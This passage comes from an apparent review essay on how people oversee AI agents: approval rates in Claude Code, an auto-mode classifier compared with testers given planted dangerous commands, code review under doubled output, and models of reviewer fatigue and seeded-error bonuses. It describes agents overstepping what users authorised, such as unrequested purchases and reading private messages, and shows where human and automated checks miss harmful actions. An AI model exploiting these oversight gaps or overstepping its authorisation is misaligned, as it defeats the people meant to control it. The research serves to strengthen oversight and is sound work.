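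Programming skill seems to have mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

The overall result is discouraging because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, a far higher rate of faults than in the hypothetical reviewer's queue. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that he would have checked serious work more closely.

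### A right answer from the wrong method

In the biology laboratory, the team found that an agent could reach a correct answer by a faulty method. They asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the numbers fell within the permitted range, and the team found the problem only by reviewing how the agent had produced them.

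The team wrote tasks, ran agents under fixed conditions and examined the records afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. This gave people time to think, but they found faults only after the analysis was complete. Such records can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a separate test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a geography question. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

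A well-chosen plot can shorten this work. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a plot of the positions of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs should move in opposite phase, so he could see at a glance if something had gone badly wrong. Passi and Singh present this as an example of monitoring during a run, although Ryo was not watching a live agent. The plot could still look normal if an agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which could happen if it confused programming languages that number the first item in a list 0 with those that number it 1.

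The third approach, steering, happens before the agent starts work. The team argued about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, which showed whether it understood the task. Detailed ones might "smuggle a solution" into the test, as the project's supervisor put it. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run.

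An overseer who just needs ordinary work done has less reason to worry about giving the answer away. The fly example suggests that such an overseer could write the essential step into the instructions ("average each fly first") and then check that step in the record. This takes much less time than reading the whole run, but it only works if someone knows beforehand which step is essential.

Passi and Singh warn that organisations may hold users responsible for agents without giving them the knowledge or authority to control them. Such users become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures they could not prevent. The laboratory is weak evidence for this, because the team designed its own tasks and could reject any result. One of the developers was closer to this position, because he used an agent that another team had set up and did not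 think his own team had any say in which model it ran on.

### Sensible economy or loss of control

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can review. A simple calculation supports this view. If 1 change in 20 contains a hidden fault, and five extra minutes of checking per change would catch half of these faults, a developer would spend 200 minutes on average to catch one. That is worthwhile for a billing system, but not for a prototype that nobody will use next week.

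Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews to support a more pessimistic interpretation. They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents. On this view, each reduction in checking makes the next harder to reverse. Some interviewees worried about this, and one said their coding was getting rusty because AI now generated everything.

Both readings could be true of the same person. The calculation depends on how common faults are and how many a check will catch, and people may be badly wrong about both. Participants in the experiment were usually confident when they missed faults. A developer could therefore reason sensibly from a false impression of the agent, saving time but also losing skill.

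These studies cannot settle the matter, because none of them followed people's checking for the months or years needed to show a gradual loss. Samir Passi is a co-author of the developer interviews, the laboratory study and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The participants were volunteers, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers also had generous computing budgets and described agents from mid-2025, which mostly did small jobs. Less experienced people overseeing longer runs may check quite differently.

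A company that tests its reviewers with seeded errors over time could plant the errors in both trivial and critical work to help tell whether reviewers are sensibly choosing to check less or losing skill. If they are choosing sensibly, they will miss more errors in the trivial work but still catch those in the critical work. In each round, the company should also give them a sample of equal difficulty to check with no time limit and no help from an agent. Reviewers who have only chosen to check less should do as well on this sample as they did at the start, while those who have lost skill will do worse. The company could also ask reviewers to predict their scores, since people who don't know what they are missing cannot decide sensibly how much to check.

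## Usage records and user tests of agent oversight

An agent's software records what users actually click when they check its work, whereas interviews rely on what users remember. Some of the most detailed published records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its older default was to ask for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with an automatic check for some subscribers. That month, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Neither article states the period its figure covers, so the difference may not be a real rise.

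### Why 97% approval is hard to interpret

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through requests by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. The approval rate doesn't show how careful users are unless we also know which requests were harmful. If the hypothetical reviewer judged all 400 requests perfectly, they would refuse the 2 harmful ones and approve 398, or 99.5%. At the Claude Code rate of 97%, they would refuse 12 requests, which could include both harmful ones or neither.

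Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This does not mean that they catch more errors in plans, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, and they may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

The 97% also excludes actions that no longer trigger a permission request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

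### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each action) replaces most approval requests. The table is calculated from the totals in the article.

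| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the classifier's share only to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, but the pattern fits the earlier concern that a filter leaves people with the cases that are hardest to judge.

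Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' practices, proposes that people review less closely as requests accumulate, but does not test this. Anthropic's result supports the hypothesis, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more requests, and so make up more of the group that had already seen 50 or more.

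The 13.6% may not apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The article also doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests, so readers can't separate the testers' skill at spotting harmful requests (their sensitivity) from their general readiness to refuse (their criterion).

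Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. Its classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, according to the company's earlier article. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but that will only help if they review those changes much more closely than the testers did.

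Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. According to a model's ratings, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is limited because it covers only flagged sessions and because users chose their own mode, so people who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

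### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of Claude Code varies with experience, using records from late 2025 and early 2026 of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

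Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action (a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms) to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary (a switch). The figures fit this account, but people who no longer receive approval requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one. Some of the extra interruptions may replace those refusals rather than reflect closer monitoring.

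The heaviest users are also unusual. Anthropic published the study five months after the first of them signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Most interruptions seem to have had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a harmful action. The interruption rate therefore measures how often people steer an agent, but is a poor measure of how many harmful actions they catch.

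The same study found that only 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. If the hypothetical reviewer's queue had the same mix and the company required approval only for irreversible actions, the reviewer would see about 3 requests a day instead of 400. However, the estimate depends on a model that judged each action out of context, and a series of reversible steps can still end in harm.

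### Code review after a target to double output

Other companies seem to have published little about how often people approve an agent's individual actions. Few developers keep such records themselves. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. Records of code review are easier to find, because developers usually submit changes to shared code as "pull requests" that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject.

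*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

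The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. AI probably does not explain all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate compares developers with colleagues in the same month and attributes an increase of about 46% to AI use.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

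| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, since good code may need no comment. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading and approved most of the additional work without reading it closely.

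Merge and revert rates changed much less. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A flat revert rate suggests that faults that quickly become obvious haven't become more common. However, developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and they may repair the code instead. The rate also misses undiscovered security flaws and code that will be difficult to maintain.

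Rare faults would hardly affect the revert rate even if developers found them all. Suppose a company normally reverts 2% of changes, and lighter review lets through one additional malicious package in every 10,000 changes. If developers reverted every one, the rate would rise to 2.01%.

Reverts may have stayed flat because automated reviewers caught the same problems or because newer models made fewer mistakes, so the flat trend does not show that the missing human reviews would have been useless either.

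Other records also suggest that people are reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. The decline in the others suggests that reviewers had less time for everyone's code, although some of those pull requests may have contained undetected AI-written code.

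Review speed is harder to interpret, because a quick merge may mean that nobody reviewed the change or that it was small and clear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, yet those from four of the five agents received more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026).

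### Checking a finished run

User tests can include known errors, which ordinary usage records lack. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. The agent displays a "trace", a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

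The second study tested three types of summary of finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to use. Each type was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

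People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this by showing a sensible sequence of steps while hiding a mistake within one of them.

For the third study, the researchers added the list to the trace and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

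| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people catch errors faster, but they caught no more of them and were more confident when they missed one. A company that measured only review time and confidence would have called the display a success. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The display plausibly raised confidence because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace reported as met, even when the trace was wrong.

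Reviewers also cannot detect an error from a display alone if nothing in the display indicates it. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a workflow diagram for reviewing finished runs. The diagram gave clearer support in two tasks where the error was visible in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real location in Europe, and a reviewer would have to know that the place was fictional or look it up.

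### Showing what an action would complete

An approval request can look harmless even when the action would complete a harmful series. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, so the reviewer can see the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

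The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval request and had them judge six safe and six unsafe requests. The table adds sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from the combined answers.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
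| The exact action as well | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (sensitivity) and more willing to refuse requests in general (a shift in criterion). The greater willingness to refuse contributed more to the increase in refusals of unsafe requests. If sensitivity had risen from 1.26 to 1.77 and the criterion had stayed the same, people would have refused about 55% of unsafe requests, rather than the 76% they did refuse.

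The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the reorganised version than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. The test used only correct summaries, but the software that would have to produce them missed about 11% of violations in a separate evaluation.

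Even people with the shortest description caught 45% of the unsafe requests in this test, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is probably partly because half of the requests in this test were unsafe, whereas dangerous commands were much rarer in Anthropic's test. The two tests also used different instructions and kinds of violation. If the hypothetical reviewer refused 14% of harmless requests, they would stop about 56 a day, and complaints would probably make the reviewer less willing to refuse.

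### Rules set before the agent starts

A company can also change the point at which people make decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

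One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the person about the rest. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approves every action | Model chooses what to ask | Sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
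| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules reduced approval requests but also weakened protection, mainly because people seldom used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the test does not show this. Yan recruited more people for the rules group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

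The model that selected which approval requests people saw removed eight harmless ones and kept all seven unrequested actions. People who saw this shorter queue blocked no more than those who saw everything, although someone trying to minimise mistakes should refuse more readily when fewer harmless requests reach them. They may not have considered the actions harmful. Among people who approved every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

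None of these tests used the same errors to compare approving individual steps, approving a plan and reviewing the finished result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study in which involving users in planning did not help them trust an agent appropriately. There is no direct evidence that people catch more of an agent's errors during planning than at other stages, though developers may still have good reasons to put most of their effort there.

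### Short tests and long records

The table compares what the main tests and records measured.

| Source | Period | Known errors | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One session | One per person | Errors caught |
| Hossain and colleagues | About 20 minutes | Six per person | Errors caught, false alarms, time, confidence |
| Yan | About 11 minutes | Seven per person | Unrequested actions blocked, requests, time |
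| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | One hour | Four per person | Errors caught, false alarms, time, confidence |
| Anthropic, usage study | About five months | None | Automatic approval, interruptions |
| He and colleagues | 28 months | None | Output, review, merges, reverts |

The tests with known errors were short, and the records that cover months contain none. A study is still needed of how well the same people detect known errors from agents over several weeks of ordinary work. It could show whether the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers goes away after a night's rest or is the start of a lasting habit. Shorter sessions would help if rest reverses the fall, but might do little if it is becoming a habit.

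Such a study could be small. If reviewers caught 17% of planted requests in their first week and 5% two months later, just over 100 planted requests in each of those two weeks would give about an 80% chance of detecting the fall, assuming independent answers. Thirty-six reviewers would be enough if each received three planted requests per week. The study could change only the text of a request, as Anthropic did, so that approving a planted command in a real project would do no damage.

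## Mathematical models of limited attention and pay

Until someone has studied reviewers for several weeks, a company has to guess how many requests one person can handle and what would make careful checking worth the effort. Mathematical models show how much depends on each guess, but they can't answer either question without measurements.

### When sending more catches less

If a reviewer judges the 400th request as carefully as the first, sending more requests can't reduce the number of harmful actions they detect. But if every request uses up some attention, harmless requests leave less for the harmful ones. Sending more requests then lets the reviewer see a larger share of the harmful actions but detect a smaller share of those they see. Once the queue includes most of the harmful actions, adding more requests reduces the total number detected.

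Turan (2026) quantifies this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The set deliberately includes many hard cases, such as disguised commands to delete files. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as blocked, and the last two groups count as dangerous in the model. A filter made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions scoring below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer.

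The model assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity (C). After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 80% reliable at the 35th review and reaches minimum reliability at the 65th. Turan tried every threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the filter allowed them or the reviewer missed them.

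| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This calculation on scored actions did not measure fatigue in people. As Turan points out, the optimum follows directly from the assumed decline. The result shows that a plausible kind of fatigue is enough to make full review worse than partial review, but not that real reviewers tire in this way.

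The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's analysis were dangerous, compared with 0.5% in the hypothetical reviewer's queue. When Turan weighted errors by severity and ignored fatigue, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. The advice therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about the reviewer.

Turan also examined whether raters agree on which actions are risky, using three versions of a language model instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic version rated 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one 45. The instructions gave the raters different attitudes to risk, so the result doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree. It does illustrate how hard it is to count misses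 without an agreed standard, which the tutors also lacked.

### How many of the 400 requests to send

With simpler, invented curves, we can calculate how many of the 400 requests the reviewer should see to catch the largest share of harmful ones. Suppose a filter ranks the day's requests by risk, the reviewer sees the first n, and the rest go ahead without review. The first n contain a share 1 − exp(−n/50) of the harmful requests, where exp(x) means e to the power x. The reviewer detects a share 0.9 exp(−n/300) of the harmful requests they see. The share of all harmful requests caught is the product of these two shares.

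| Requests sent | Harmful requests the reviewer sees | Share of those detected | Share of all harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 76% | 48% |
| 97 | 86% | 65% | 56% |
| 200 | 98% | 46% | 45% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 24% | 24% |

When the reviewer receives 97 requests, 14% of all harmful requests go ahead unseen, and the reviewer sees but misses another 30%. Sending the other 303 requests as well would let the reviewer see that 14%, but the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches among those seen would fall from 65% to 24%.

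The best number is the point at which one more request adds as much by showing the reviewer more harmful actions as it takes away by tiring them. For curves of this shape, it is

n = a × ln(1 + b/a),

where a is the constant for the filter (50 here) and b is the constant for fatigue (300). This gives 50 × ln 7, or about 97. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Best number to send | Caught at that number | Caught if all 400 are sent |
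|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 97 | 56% | 24% |
| Fatigue half as fast (b = 600) | 128 | 67% | 46% |
| Worse filter (a = 100) | 139 | 43% | 23% |
| Both changes | 195 | 56% | 45% |
| No ranking at all | 300 | 25% | 24% |
| No fatigue | 400 | 90% | 90% |

Slower fatigue and a worse filter are both reasons to send the reviewer more requests, but the reviewer catches more harmful ones when fatigue is slower and fewer when the filter is worse. If the requests aren't ranked, shortening the queue hardly helps, because each request left out is as likely to be harmful as any other. The row for slower fatigue also describes two reviewers who each see half the queue.

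The company doesn't need to find the exact optimum. With the original curves, any number between 70 and 140 catches at least 53%.

The order of the requests may matter as much as their number. Under the invented curve, a long queue reduces detection from the first request, as it might if the reviewer hurried all day. If the reviewer instead tires only as the day goes on, and harmful requests are scattered through the day, the best number to send rises to about 130. The reviewer then catches 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 50% if the company sends all 400. If the riskiest requests always came first, the later ones could not affect earlier decisions, and a reviewer who saw all 400 would catch about 77%. Agents would have to hold their requests until the filter had ranked them, which is possible only when the work can wait.

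### Measured fatigue

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their system, FALCON, decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image, based partly on how many images the person has already classified. They assumed that people improve briefly as they warm up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. The people were simulated here too, and FALCON did better than methods that ignore fatigue. But when the simulated people hardly tired, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to either the person or the AI.

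Zhang and colleagues compared their curve with real data once, using a 1997 study of people reading mammograms. In that study, the rate of correct recalls for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The decline they invented for the reviewer is steeper, with the detection rate falling from 90% to 64% as the queue grows to 100 requests.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* is a much larger study, covering 360 experts and about 1.07 million women. Screening found cancer in about 8 women in 1,000, close to the reviewer's 5 harmful requests in 1,000. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change measurably as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break. Even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the odds of detection fell by only about a fifth over those 200 cases.

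Other screening evidence is mixed. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* that seven readers had a recall rate 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. But fewer recalls need not mean more missed cancers. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* cites studies in which reading without interruptions reduced recalls but not the number of cancers found, and one in which detection fell.

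Mammogram readers are specialists looking at a familiar kind of image, so their results may not apply to reviewing agent requests. If fatigue caused the lower refusal rate late in Anthropic's test sessions, that rate suggests a much steeper decline than the invented curve does.

Under the invented curves, sending a tiring reviewer too many requests is a worse mistake than sending a tireless one too few. If the company limits the queue to 97 requests and its reviewer doesn't tire, the reviewer catches 77% of harmful requests instead of 90%. If the company sends all 400 and the reviewer does tire, the reviewer catches 24% instead of 56%. On these figures, the company should send everything only if it is more than about 70% sure that fatigue isn't a problem.

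Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for fatigue in usage records. Possible signs are reviews that become quicker while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex, and reviewers disagreeing with the agent less often over time. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, because the breast-screening experts also became faster during a session with no measurable loss in detection. Designers could measure the decline in detection directly by seeding errors at different times of day and on days with queues of different lengths.

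Fatigue could also depend on how many requests are still waiting instead of how many the reviewer has already handled. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models queues for human review, treats reviewers as perfect and constant but proposes this kind of fatigue as an extension. With that extension, reviewers could be less accurate after a break if the queue grew while they were away.

### Errors that occur together

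The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to detect every harmful request they see. But a harmful request that the filter ranks low may also look harmless to a person, as the results from Anthropic's testers suggested. If so, low-ranked requests are worth even less attention than the curves indicate, and the best number to send to the reviewer is smaller.

Shared errors matter more when two reviewers see the same requests. Two reviewers with 97 requests each and independent errors would together catch 75% of all harmful requests, compared with 56% for one reviewer. If both missed the same harmful requests, the second reviewer would add nothing.

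*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for a trial in the English screening programme, identifies one way this could happen. Two readers examined each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if they tired, both would be tired when they reached the same women's images. The plan was to give the readers different orders. A company could also give each reviewer its agents' requests in a different order at almost no cost, but this would help only if reviewers get worse during a session.

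### The bonus that makes a check worthwhile

Reviewers may also check less because careful checking isn't worth the effort to them. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues that as AI becomes more reliable, more of a person's checking finds nothing, so a company has to offer more to keep that person checking. This description relies on the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a short article written with the help of generative AI.

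A small formula captures the argument. Suppose the company pays a bonus for each harmful request that the reviewer catches. Careful checking costs the reviewer some effort and increases the chance of detecting a harmful request. The expected extra income from one check is

bonus × error rate × gain in detection.

The check is worthwhile if this at least equals the cost of the effort, so the smallest sufficient bonus is

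bonus = effort cost / (error rate × gain in detection).

Suppose the reviewer would accept $0.50 for the effort of one careful check, and the check raises the chance of detection from 10% to 90%. If 5% of requests are harmful, the bonus has to be $12.50. At the reviewer's actual rate of 0.5%, it has to be $125, and if the agents became ten times safer, it would have to be $1,250.

The company's total spending on bonuses doesn't have to rise, because the bonus for each catch grows only as catches become rarer. A careful reviewer catches an average of 1.8 harmful requests a day at the 0.5% rate and 18 at the 5% rate, and earns $225 in either case.

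The total rises sharply if the company pays for correct decisions instead of caught errors. A careful check makes a decision only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be correct, so the reward would have to be $125 for every correct decision. That comes to almost $50,000 a day, nearly all of it for requests that were harmless anyway. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that such payments must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate, and that more complicated rules based on accuracy cannot keep the cost bounded as errors disappear. Their model doesn't allow negative payments. A $125 fine for each miss would create the same incentive more cheaply, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

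A reviewer paid for catches could collect $250 by refusing all 400 requests without reading them. Deducting just under 60 cents for each wrongful refusal would remove this strategy's advantage over careful checking, if we ignore the careful reviewer's own false alarms. The company would also have to investigate every refusal to find out which ones deserved a bonus.

The $125 is also roughly the amount of harm above which checking saves the company money. If an average harmful request would cost the company $50, careful checks of every request cost more than they save, but they are cheap compared with losing a customer database. Accepting occasional failures, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists as one result of the paradox, may be the right decision when the errors are minor.

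It also suggests that some organisations may rationally prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier model, in which a better algorithm can worsen combined results by reducing human effort. However, making an agent worse is an expensive way to keep someone alert if the company can concentrate the existing errors instead. About 1.8% of the 97 requests that the filter ranks highest are harmful, so the bonus needed for checking them is only about $35. The Wharton article's advice to use AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses relies on the same effect.

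Effort can also explain why people follow an AI that they could improve on. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − effort cost / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

If thinking costs $0.50 and the reward and penalty are $5 each, the person will follow the AI even when their own judgement would be up to 5 percentage points more accurate. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. For a reviewer of agents, such a bonus would have to reward forming an independent view, because a bonus just for refusing would encourage needless refusals.

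### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding tasks on which the AI's answer is known to be wrong, and paying a bonus for each one that the person corrects. The person then chooses a level of effort at which

share of seeded tasks × value of the bonus × extra detection from a little more effort = cost of that effort.

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this equation, so the bonus can stay the same as the AI improves.

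If the company adds 19 seeded requests to the reviewer's 400, 21 of the 419 requests are harmful, or about 5%. The bonus needed for each catch falls from $125 to about $12.50 if the company pays for both real and seeded catches. If it pays only for seeded catches, the bonus needed is about $13.80, but the company would already know which refusals had earned the bonus.

Total bonuses stay about the same, at roughly $236 a day, but the reviewer's income becomes much steadier. If harmful requests arrive at random and average two a day, a careful reviewer would earn no bonus on about one day in six when no requests are seeded. With 19 seeded requests, that would almost never happen.

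Seeded errors also take time. At 72 seconds each, reviewing 19 seeded requests takes 23 minutes of the reviewer's day, and if each takes five minutes to prepare, someone else spends over an hour and a half on them. The extra requests also tire the reviewer, which reduces the detection rate by about 6% under the invented fatigue curve and offsets some of the benefit of greater effort.

The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to recognise the seeded requests. If they can always tell, they have no financial reason to check the others. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing the AI's real past mistakes, since artificial ones may look different. Partial recognition weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. In one of their simulations, reviewers thought ordinary tasks were 20% less likely to be seeded than if the two kinds had been indistinguishable, and the method still did better than the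 alternatives.

Keeping the whole scheme secret would be a mistake, because a bonus can't motivate reviewers who don't know about it. The model assumes that people know both the bonus and the share of seeded tasks. Some reviewers may still resent the tests, or dismiss a suspicious real request as another test and fail to report it. Telling them right after each decision whether the request was seeded, as airports do with false threats, would reduce the second risk.

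Evidence for the scheme is limited to proofs and simulations. In the main simulations, it reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70 to 80%, but the simulated workers chose their effort according to the same kind of formula. Real reviewers might respond less predictably.

### Checking from duty

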